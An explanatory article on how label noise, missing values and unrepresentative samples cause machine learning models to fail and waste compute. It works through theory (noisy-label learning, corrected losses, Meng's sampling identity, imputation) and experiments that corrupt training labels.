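# Poor data and label noise as causes of model failure and wasted compute in machine learning

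## What counts as poor data, model failure and wasted compute

Machine learning builds computer programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. Such a program, called a model, can sort medical images, estimate house prices or write text, and what it can do depends heavily on the data its developers used. Poor data has faults that matter for the model's purpose: wrong answers, gaps, or a mix of cases unlike the mix the model will be used on. These faults can make a model fail or make developers use more computation than good data would have required. Researchers disagree about the size of both effects, especially for the largest language models, which train on so much text that some doubt they need clean data at all.

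### How a model learns

Take a program that should recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers collect examples, each an X-ray with a label, the answer attached to it ("pneumonia" or "healthy"). The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which large language models have billions. For each X-ray the model computes a prediction, and a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into one number: large for a confident mistake, near zero for a correct answer. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small. In the notation of Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

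R = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of the n examples, yᵢ its label, Θ the parameters and f(xᵢ; Θ) the prediction. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, moves all of them a short step, and takes the next batch. A full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training often runs for many.

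This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct. If a radiologist labelled a healthy lung "pneumonia", the loss falls when the model predicts pneumonia for that image, so training on it adjusts the parameters towards the wrong answer. Large neural networks have enough parameters to memorise even wrong labels. Developers therefore judge a model on a test set of examples not used in training and report its accuracy, the share of those examples it gets right.

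Language models learn by the same steps, but most of their labels come from the text itself. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and the label is the token that comes next. The typical fault at this stage is a junk document, and the usual remedy is filtering, or dropping documents that look poor. Labels in the ordinary sense appear later, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems, in maths for example, and receives a reward when an automatic check, the verifier, accepts its answer. A wrong reference answer in the verifier has the same effect as a wrong label.

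### Wrong labels

The noise rate η is the share of labels that are wrong. If annotators mislabelled 500 of 10,000 X-rays, η is 0.05. This rate is not very informative unless one also knows which X-rays were mislabelled.

Random label noise, such as a clerk's typing slip, occurs regardless of what the example looks like, while systematic noise depends on the class or on the individual example. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) illustrates both kinds of systematic noise. If annotators confuse lions with leopards but never with trees, their errors depend on the class. If they mistake only big yellowish cats for lions, their errors also depend on the individual picture. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) points out that blurry X-rays are mislabeled more often than sharp ones.

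The harm from label noise depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on the noise rate η. Suppose there are ten classes and η = 0.4, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each wrong class then receives about 4% of the labels, against 60% for the right one, so a model that learns the most common label for each sort of picture will still be correct. If all the errors go to a single wrong class, the margin shrinks to 60% against 40%. Now suppose η is only 0.05, but the errors are exactly the 5% of X-rays that show a faint, early pneumonia, which the annotators always miss. Every label for those patients is wrong, and collecting more data in the same way only adds more wrong labels.

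*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) attributes label errors to too little information, expert mistakes, subjective questions and data-entry slips. Two experts marking the same electrocardiogram, for example, often draw its boundaries in slightly different places. Song and colleagues add two more sources: cheap labels bought from non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and labels taken automatically from the text surrounding an image on a web page. A tired annotator's slips are probably close to random, but ambiguous questions concentrate errors on the hard cases, and an automatic labeller tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same pattern occurs, so both produce systematic noise. Song and colleagues report that published estimates of the share of wrong labels in real datasets range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

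### Missing values and unrepresentative samples

A missing value is a blank in the inputs, such as an absent blood-test result. Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing, a practice that dates to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. In the notation used here, M is the pattern of blanks and X is the complete data, including the values nobody recorded.

| Mechanism | Definition | Why the blood test is blank |
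|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | P(M given X) = P(M) | The laboratory dropped the tube |
| Missing at random (MAR) | P(M given X) = P(M given the observed part of X) | Doctors order the test less often for young patients, and the record contains each patient's age |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | M depends on the missing values themselves | The machine prints nothing when the result is above its range |

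Despite its name, data "missing at random" (MAR) does follow a pattern, but one that the recorded data account for. Fan (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, uses the example of a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women. The blanks are MAR as long as withholding doesn't also depend on the weight itself. If heavier men withhold more often, the blanks are missing not at random (MNAR), and the dataset alone would not reveal the difference.

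When values are missing completely at random (MCAR), the complete rows are a random sample of all rows, so deleting the incomplete ones adds no bias. But it can remove most of the data. If each of 20 columns is blank in 5% of rows, independently of the others, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of rows are complete. The alternative is imputation, which fills the blanks with estimates. Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues note in *Handling imperfection* that this can turn a missing-data problem into an inaccurate-data problem, because the estimates may be wrong.

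A dataset with perfect labels and no blanks can still be poor if it is unrepresentative, meaning that its mix of cases differs from the mix the model will be used on. This would happen if all the X-rays came from one city hospital with one make of scanner, but the model was meant for rural clinics. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured a mild version of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested them on books, Wikipedia and other text. Better models had lower loss on both the familiar and the unfamiliar text, but the gap between the two stayed roughly constant.

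*The Effects of Data Quality on ML-Model Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) also studies faults such as duplicates, uneven class sizes and inconsistent spellings ("New York" and "NYC" in one column).

### Three ways to fail

The plainest failure is lower accuracy: the model gets more new cases wrong than it would have with better data.

A misleading test score is a separate problem, because the model may be fine and the measurement wrong. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 95% of the time, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. It scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, where the last term counts the cases in which both the model and the label are wrong. A perfect model would score 0.95. Systematic noise can instead inflate the score. If the annotators who missed every faint pneumonia also labelled the test set, a model that repeats their mistake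 can score 100%.

Breakdown in use is failure on real cases after release. A model trained on X-rays from one hospital may pass a properly run test with correct labels, because the test X-rays came from the same hospital, and then fail at a rural clinic. More careful labelling would not have prevented this failure.

### From parameters to electricity

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). For language models Kaplan and colleagues derived a short rule:

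compute ≈ 6 × N × D

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4. D counts tokens processed, so text that the model goes through three times counts three times.

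The rule is an approximation that leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, so the rule underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. For models that handle images as well as text, *ScAn-Bench* (2026) measures the operations for one sample and multiplies by the number of samples.

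For example, the open Swiss language model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The developers' paper, *Apertus* (2025), reports 6.74 × 10²⁴. The most advanced models now take around 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

Converting FLOPs to energy takes two more steps. The first is to divide the FLOPs by the number of operations a chip actually performs per hour, which gives chip-hours, usually called GPU-hours. The actual rate is well below the advertised peak. Meta reported 38–43% of peak for its Llama 3.1 models, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own estimates. The second step is to multiply GPU-hours by the power each GPU draws. The Apertus team's estimate used 4,096 GPUs running for 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, at an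 assumed 560 watts each, which comes to about 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

That figure leaves out cooling and other overheads. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 to cover the building, or about 2.1 in total. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses 2.44 for a data centre at peak load, and the difference comes entirely from its higher figure for the building. Two reports on the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they count overheads. On one machine running at a steady rate, though, energy use rises in proportion to compute, so processing a fifth more tokens uses about a fifth more electricity.

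### An accounting of waste

Wasted compute is compute beyond what better data would have needed to reach the same performance. The costs fit in one line:

total cost = number of training runs × cost per run + cost of curation

Curation is the checking, cleaning, filtering and selecting of data. The first term resembles a formula in *Green AI* (2019), where Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues made the compute needed for a result proportional to the compute for one example, times the size of the dataset, times the number of experiments. They acknowledged leaving out epochs, and they had no term for curation. With epochs included, the compute per run is compute per example × number of examples × epochs, and poor data can raise every factor.

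These factors multiply, as a hypothetical example shows. With clean labels, a team needs 100,000 X-rays, 10 epochs and 5 runs, or 5 million example-passes. With noisy labels, it needs 150,000 X-rays, 12 epochs, 6 runs and a training method that uses twice as much compute per example. The total is equivalent to 21.6 million passes, more than four times as much. Curation would be worthwhile if it cost less than the compute for the extra 16.6 million passes, and it could be worth more than that if other projects can reuse the cleaned data.

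Evidence that poor data increases the number of examples needed is stronger than evidence that it lengthens training. Frénay and Kabán report that label noise can increase the number of examples needed. Theorists express this effect as an effective sample size, the number of clean, representative examples from which a model would learn as much as it does from the flawed set. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) asserts that low-quality data can require more iterations and more energy, but gives no measurement. Many developers also fix the length of a run in advance, as Kaplan and colleagues did, so poor data produces a worse model with the same compute. Expressing that as wasted compute requires estimating how much less compute would have reached the same loss with better data. This usually calls for a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of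 data and sometimes data quality.

Methods that use more compute are easier to identify, since some of the noise-resistant techniques that Song and colleagues survey train several networks, or train in several rounds, to pick out the correctly labelled examples.

Repeated runs may be the largest source of wasted compute, and they are the hardest to measure. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute spending at three AI companies. Neither source gives a separate figure for runs repeated because of bad data, and developers would do much of this experimentation even with perfect data.

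Curating data with models also uses compute. For Olmo 3, generating synthetic training data and discarding problems that were too easy caused an estimated 675 tonnes of CO₂ emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from the final training runs. Poor data can also reduce accuracy in ways that can't be measured as wasted compute. If annotators always miss faint pneumonia, no amount of training on their labels will match the accuracy of a model trained on correct ones.

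### Why the kinds of evidence differ

Budach and colleagues deliberately damaged datasets by set amounts, in the training data, the test data or both. Because they changed only the data, they could attribute any drop in performance to the damage. Investigators can rarely isolate the data this way when a product fails. Hagn and colleagues attribute a fatal collision between a self-driving car and a truck in Florida to inaccurate training labels, but they support the claim only with a citation. To confirm it, someone would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and show that it now recognises the truck, while ruling out the sensors and the rest of the software as causes. In experiments with deliberate damage, however, the researchers choose the errors, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) warns that one common way of generating artificial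 noise may not reproduce the mistakes of human experts. An experiment can therefore show that wrong labels lower accuracy and still badly misestimate how much harm a hospital's actual labelling errors do.

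## What theory predicts about noisy, missing and unrepresentative data

An experiment measures only the harm from the errors its designers introduced, while a proof covers every dataset whose errors arise in a particular way. The proof doesn't apply to data whose errors arise differently, so its assumptions about the source of the errors matter more than its algebra.

### Labels that flip at random

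Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, set up the basic case with a customs officer who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period the officer searches every traveller, which produces labelled examples, and then picks one rule from a list of K candidates. One rule on the list is exactly right. If the searches never go wrong, any rule that fits all of them will do, and the officer needs

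(1/ε) × ln(K/δ)

searches to end up with a rule that is wrong about at most a share ε of travellers, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.2, δ = 0.02 and a list of 1,000 rules, that is 55 searches. A list of a million rules needs only 89.

Now suppose each search goes wrong with probability η, below one half, whoever the traveller is. The officer overlooks a stash, or a smuggler has hidden something in an innocent person's bag. Perhaps no rule fits all the results any more, so the officer takes the one with the fewest disagreements. A rule that is wrong about a share e of travellers disagrees with a result when the rule is wrong and the search right, or the other way round. Its disagreement rate is

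e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has e = 0 and disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η, which is still the lowest rate of any rule. But noise shrinks its lead over a rule with error ε from ε to ε(1 − 2η). At η = 0.3, a lead of 20 percentage points becomes 8. The number of examples needed to tell two noisy rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so it has (1 − 2η)² in its denominator.

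The officer doesn't need to know η beforehand, because the lowest disagreement rate on the list estimates it. But noise can make the best rule harder to find. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for rules of the form "all of these features are present", meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. However, they also gave a fast algorithm that learns a broader class of rules from noisy examples by testing each part of a rule separately.

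### The corrected loss and the price of noise

Most current models minimise a loss instead of choosing from a list. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to adjust almost any loss for two-class problems so that random flips cancel out on average. When both classes flip at the same rate η, the adjusted version is

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss(observed label) − η × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2η)

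To see why this works, let a be the loss against the true label and b the loss against the wrong one. With probability 1 − η the observed label is right, and the corrected loss is [(1 − η)a − ηb]/(1 − 2η). With probability η it is wrong, and the corrected loss is [(1 − η)b − ηa]/(1 − 2η). In the weighted average, the terms in b cancel and the coefficient of a is [(1 − η)² − η²]/(1 − 2η), which equals 1. The corrected loss therefore averages to a, the loss against the true label, without anyone having to know which labels are wrong.

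For example, a model might give a 90% probability of pneumonia to an X-ray that does show it. With the usual logarithmic loss, a is 0.105 for the correct label and b is 2.303 for the wrong one. If labels are wrong with probability η = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.63 when the observed label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, or about 0.105, which matches the loss on the correct label. But the corrected loss varies more from example to example, because dividing by 1 − 2η = 0.6 widens the gap between the two possible values from 2.20 to 3.66.

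That extra fluctuation is the price of the noise. Stretching differences by 1/(1 − 2η) multiplies the variance, which is measured in squares, by 1/(1 − 2η)². The typical error of an average over D examples is proportional to √(variance/D). Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, draw the consequence that D noisy examples do the work of

effective sample size = D × (1 − 2η)²

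clean ones.

| Noise rate η | Data needed, relative to clean data | Correct labels in 100,000 examples | Effective sample size of 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 90,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 80,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 70,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 60,000 | 4,000 |

With the model and the number of epochs fixed, training compute rises by the same multiple as the data. The table also shows that a wrong label is much worse than no label. At η = 0.4, deleting every mislabeled example would leave 60,000 clean examples, while keeping them all gives the equivalent of only 4,000. A real filter also removes good examples, though, and may not help enough to justify the resources it uses.

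These multipliers show only roughly how the effect of label noise grows. Natarajan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the model's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2η), so the true error can be smaller. The formula also applies only to two classes. With more classes and errors spread evenly across the wrong labels, the right label keeps a larger lead over each wrong one at the same η. Subramanyam and colleagues found a gentler decline when they corrupted the training text of language models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a separate theory.

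A developer may not need the correction if both classes flip at the same rate. Natarajan and colleagues proved that the best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best one for the true labels, because it still picks whichever class has a true probability above one half. Given enough data, a flexible model trained in the ordinary way will approach this classifier, but simple models have no such guarantee. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites an earlier proof that random flips at equal rates can make a linear model trained with a standard type of loss perform close to chance.

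### Errors with a pattern

The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the input and that the developer knows the error rate or can estimate it. The mildest violation is a flip rate that differs between the classes. Suppose annotators miss 30% of pneumonias at random but never label a healthy lung as pneumonia. The result of Natarajan and colleagues implies that a model that fits these labels perfectly will call an X-ray "pneumonia" only if the true probability is above 0.5/0.7, or 71%. It will classify every patient between 50% and 71% as healthy, and training on more data from the same annotators will only bring the model closer to this wrong threshold.

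The developer can repair this fault if they know the two rates. A general version of the corrected loss divides by 1 minus the sum of the rates, which is 0.7 here, and needs about twice as much data. The developer can instead weight the "pneumonia" labels more heavily, here 0.65 to 0.35, which moves the threshold back to 50%. But the developer must first find the rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in practice. Earlier methods estimated them from clean labels, from several noisy labels per example, or with further assumptions. Natarajan and colleagues treated the rates as settings to tune by trial.

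Label errors do more harm when their rate depends on the individual example. Angluin and Laird give a case with two kinds of example, both truly positive. The rare kind makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels flipped, while the common kind makes up 90% and has 48% flipped. The correct rule, "both are positive", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of labels. The wrong rule, "only the common kind is positive", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. The wrong rule therefore fits the labels better, even though fewer than half of them are wrong.

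More data makes the model more likely to learn the annotators' mistake. The two rules differ only on the rare kind, so the wrong one fits the labels better whenever most of the rare examples are labeled negative. The chance of that is 63% with 10 rare examples and about 97% with 100, and it is practically certain with 1,000.

In principle, a corrected loss exists for this case too, but it requires the flip probabilities for each individual input, as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains. The noisy labels alone don't determine these probabilities. If annotators call a certain kind of shadow "healthy" 60% of the time, the shadow may be harmless in 60% of patients, or it may always be pneumonia that annotators usually miss. Both possibilities produce the same dataset, so distinguishing them requires checking some cases another way, such as with a biopsy or a later scan.

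Under the formula for random flips, a noise rate of η = 0.05 requires only 23% more data, but the extra data doesn't help if the errors are faint pneumonias that annotators always miss. The limit is even stricter when an adversary chooses the errors. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide class of problems, no algorithm can reliably reach an error of ε once the share of malicious examples is ε or more.

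### Samples that do not match the population

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out the damage that an unrepresentative sample does in the simplest possible task, estimating an average over a population. For any sample, however someone collected it,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the value of the quantity. If people with high values are slightly more likely to be in the sample, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

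The derivation uses a marker R, equal to 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The gap between the two averages is the covariance of R with the quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, here ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the identity. The identity is exact, and its only condition is that the recorded values are true.

Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election and estimated from a large survey that ρ between being a Trump supporter and reporting it was about −0.005. Even a correlation this small can cause a sizeable error. If 1% of an evenly split electorate answers a survey, a correlation of 0.005 in size arises when 1.05% of one candidate's supporters answer and 0.95% of the other's. The survey result is then 52.5% to 47.5%.

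How many truly random respondents would give an error of that size? Setting the two squared errors equal yields, to a close approximation,

effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) × 40,000 ≈ 400

For a given ρ and fraction of the population sampled, the effective sample size does not depend on the size of the population. One per cent of eligible US voters is about 2.3 million people, but their answers give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random ones would. In a country four times as large, 1% would be over nine million people, and the equivalent random sample would still be 400 at the same ρ. Treating the 2.3 million as a random sample would give a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, when the actual error is 2.5 points. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this tendency of more data to increase false confidence.

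According to a blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a sample of 99% of the population gives almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased, but this does not hold for large samples that are not nearly complete. Meng calculates that at ρ = 0.05, even a sample of half of all eligible US voters, 115 million people, would be no more informative than a random sample of 400.

No one can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. Meng could calculate it only because the election revealed the true vote shares. In place of an election result, a developer can use a modest random sample of the cases the model will handle, with carefully checked answers.

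Meng's identity is about averages, and Meng left predictions for individuals to a sequel. The identity still applies exactly to a test score, which is an average over cases. If easy X-rays are slightly more likely to enter the test set, the measured accuracy is too high, even if the test set is huge. The training loss is also an average, so for any fixed parameters the identity gives the gap between the loss on the training set and the loss over the population.

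Training compares parameter settings with one another, so a gap between the sample and the population does no harm if it is the same for every setting. Suppose a hospital's records contain too many old patients. Any estimate of average age from them will be wrong, but a flexible model can still learn the right prediction for every age if age is one of the inputs and the selection had nothing to do with the diagnosis within each age group. It has fewer young patients to learn from, but more records will make up for that. More records won't help if the hospital admits no young patients at all, or if it selects patients for reasons that are related to the diagnosis and absent from the inputs. Depending on how the data was selected, a model trained on two million conveniently collected examples may learn far more than it would from 400 random ones, or it may learn something false.

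### Filling in the blanks

Missing values are also a kind of selection, one that removes single values instead of whole people. Statisticians have long warned against filling blanks with the column's average, because this shrinks the spread of the data and pulls correlations towards zero. More accurate guesses only partly avoid these problems. *Predicting missing values* (2026) argues that imputation should serve the later analysis, and recommends adding noise to the predicted values to preserve the data's variability.

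For prediction, the conclusion is more favourable to crude methods. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An input X is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the answer is X² plus a random error, and X is blank half the time, completely at random. When X is blank, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3. A model trained only on complete rows learns to square its input, so if a developer fills the blank with the average of X, 1/2, the model predicts 1/4.

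One remedy is to fill the blanks with 1/2 during training as well. Genuine values almost never equal exactly 1/2, so a flexible model can learn that 1/2 marks a blank and predict 1/3 there. Josse and colleagues proved that this works in general for a column whose blanks depend only on the other, fully recorded columns (a MAR mechanism). Any constant works if it is the same in training and in use. Another remedy is to keep the model trained on complete data, fill each blank many times with plausible random values, and average the predictions. The squares of many random draws of X average 1/3. This is also optimal under MAR if the model and the random draws are right, but it multiplies the compute for each prediction by the number of draws.

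*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) went much further, proving that almost any smooth method of imputation allows optimal prediction, with blanks in any number of columns and under every mechanism, including values missing not at random (MNAR). The proof is geometric. If each row of a three-column table is a point in space, then after imputation the rows that had one blank all lie on a surface, those that had two lie on a curve, and those that had three lie at a single point. For almost all imputation methods these shapes hardly overlap, so a model can use a point's position to identify which values were blank and apply the right prediction for that pattern.

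"Optimal" here means as good as the recorded values allow. A model that answers 1/3 for every blank X is optimal in this sense, even though it cannot determine what X was.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, which matters because a table with d columns has 2^d possible patterns of blanks, each of which may need its own prediction rule. Twenty columns give more than a million patterns. Le Morvan and colleagues note that even if the true relation is linear, filling blanks with a constant can break the best predictor into 2^d linear pieces. Better imputation doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. If each blank receives its expected value given the rest of the row, the best predictor generally has sudden jumps, which take more examples to learn.

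The practical importance of this is less clear than the proofs suggest. In simulations with 50 columns, half of the entries deleted and 100,000 training rows, Le Morvan and colleagues found that a neural network came close to the optimum on ideally imputed data, with or without jumps. With realistic imputation and MNAR blanks, it did markedly better when they added a mask, which is a set of extra columns recording which values were blank. In theory, a mask doesn't help with unlimited data if values are missing completely at random. But Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, found across 19 datasets that it helped even then, so real datasets are evidently too small for the theory to describe them fully.

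The result for MNAR data also requires the blanks to arise in the same way when the model is in use as they did in training. For example, when the laboratory machine prints nothing for values above its range, a model can learn from patients' outcomes that a blank means a very high value. Josse and colleagues point out that a study may lead practitioners to measure a variable more systematically, which changes the pattern of blanks in the model's input.

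### What more data can buy

Random noise and biased selection both lower a dataset's effective sample size, but collecting more data in the same way reduces only the error from noise. Suppose a pollster questions 1,120 voters chosen at random, and random errors flip a fifth of their answers, a rate the pollster knows. Those answers are as informative as 1,120 × 0.36, or about 400, clean ones, and so are the 2.3 million accurate but self-selected answers in Meng's example. The pollster can halve the error by questioning about 4,500 people. Adding another million respondents to the self-selected survey doesn't help if they arrive in the same proportion of 1.05 to 0.95. The correlation ρ rises as the sample grows, which cancels the benefit of sampling a larger share of the population, and the result stays at 52.5%.

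Collecting more data can make up for some missing values but not others. In the earlier example with 20 columns, completely random blanks leave only 36% of rows complete, so making up for the deleted rows takes 2.8 times as much data, the same multiple as for 20% random flips. But if the laboratory replaces its machine with one that has a wider range, a blank no longer means a very high value, and more records from the old machine only reinforce a pattern that no longer holds.

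## Experiments that corrupt training labels

A controlled experiment on label noise starts from a dataset with trusted labels. The researchers change a chosen share of the training labels, train a model on the altered data and test it on examples whose labels they did not change.

### Memorising wrong labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) randomized all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labeled training set but 9.8% on the test photographs, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and it scored 85.8% on the test. A developer therefore can't tell from training accuracy that the labels are bad.

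On the larger ImageNet dataset, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a network still fitted 95.2% of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples that have d input numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their CIFAR-10 network. It is still unclear why networks that can memorise any labelling do well on new cases when trained on correct labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from these experiments.

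Zhang and colleagues' networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The loss fell slowly at first, while the corrections from different images conflicted, and then quickly once the network began to fit. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, both the fitting time and the final test error rose with the share randomised.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) examined when memorisation happens during training. The researchers gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked early, before the network had fitted most of its training set, and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

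Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly every time, because those examples follow patterns that many others share. A randomly wrong label follows no such pattern, so the network has to fit it individually, which takes longer.

A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks saves compute and gets a better model than one who continues. However, Arpit and colleagues found that the peak was lower when more labels were wrong, so stopping early does not undo the damage. Finding the peak also requires held-out examples. Their labels can contain random errors, because a more accurate model will still agree with them more often. But if they contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, measured accuracy will peak when the model best reproduces the annotators'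 mistakes.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how many epochs a network needs to fit its whole training set, and found that this number grew faster with the size of the dataset when the data were noisy. This is weak evidence about label noise, because the experiment replaced images with random pixels and left the labels unchanged. They also found some evidence that noisy data require bigger models, which use more compute per example. On MNIST, reaching the best accuracy took a larger network with noisy data than with clean data, but they saw no such relationship with random labels on CIFAR-10. Dropout, a simple precaution that switches off random parts of the network during training, limited the memorising of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

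### A hundred random labels for every correct one

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers kept every correctly labelled example and added α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST with α = 100, a small image network still classified 91% of test digits correctly. Since a random label is correct a tenth of the time, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A deeper network scored 85% on CIFAR-10 with α = 10. On ImageNet with α = 5, the correct category was among a network's top five guesses over 70% of the time.

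When Zhang and colleagues randomised a label, they usually destroyed a correct one, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and added wrongly labelled examples. An annotator's mistake is more like Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because it uses up an example that could have been labelled correctly. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correctly labelled examples does more harm than adding wrongly labelled ones, and that clean labels always gave better results than the same amount of data with noisy labels.

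Tolerating more noise also required more data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000, and at a fixed number of epochs compute grows by the same factor. This is close to the growth predicted by the theory of random flips. For two classes, this kind of dilution makes 1 − 2η equal to 1/(1 + α), so the data requirement should grow with (1 + α)². Going from α = 10 to α = 50 gives (51/11)², or 21.5. Because the experiment had ten classes, the match is only rough support for the square law.

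Rolnick and colleagues' explanation is that the corrections from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. If so, larger batches should help, and on MNIST they did, for batch sizes from 32 to 256. Smaller training steps also worked better on noisier data. For each noise level, the team trained a separate model at each of four step sizes and kept the best, which quadrupled the number of runs.

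Errors cancel out only if they are spread across different wrong labels. With α = 20, the team made one wrong label steadily more common for each digit. Accuracy held up until that label was almost as common as the right one, then collapsed. None of these experiments tested the most damaging kind of systematic noise, in which errors depend on the individual picture, because their errors depended at most on the class.

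### Errors that people and search engines make

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that small changes in how researchers generate artificial noise can lead to contradictory findings, and give Zhang's and Rolnick's results as an example. To build a benchmark from real mistakes, they ran Google image searches for the classes in two existing datasets, one of everyday objects and one of 196 car models, and asked three to five people whether each image's label was correct. They collected about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. They then replaced between 5% and 80% of the original training images with web images whose labels the checkers had rejected, and built a matching series by flipping labels at random.

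The web errors differed from random flips in three ways. The wrong images looked more like correct ones, since a search for one car model is more likely to return a similar car than a bird. The errors also depended on the individual image. Finally, many of the wrong images belonged to no class in the dataset, whereas an image with a flipped label always belongs to another class in the dataset.

Some of these differences make the noise less harmful. Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes. Accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and adding pure static did no harm. The network learns little about the relevant classes from irrelevant pictures. Errors biased towards easily confused classes also did slightly less damage than errors biased towards arbitrary ones. Experiments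 that flip labels may therefore overstate how much careless web labels lower average accuracy, but they understate the harm to cases that people consistently confuse.

Experts' labeling mistakes have their own patterns. For *Noisy Ostracods*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) photographed 71,466 specimens of ostracods, tiny crustaceans with shells, which specialists had identified over ten years of research in Hong Kong. They rechecked 14,320 of the images and found problems with 795, or about 5.6%. Of these, 475 were unusable, for example because the shell was broken or the photograph was overexposed, and 320 were labeled with the wrong genus.

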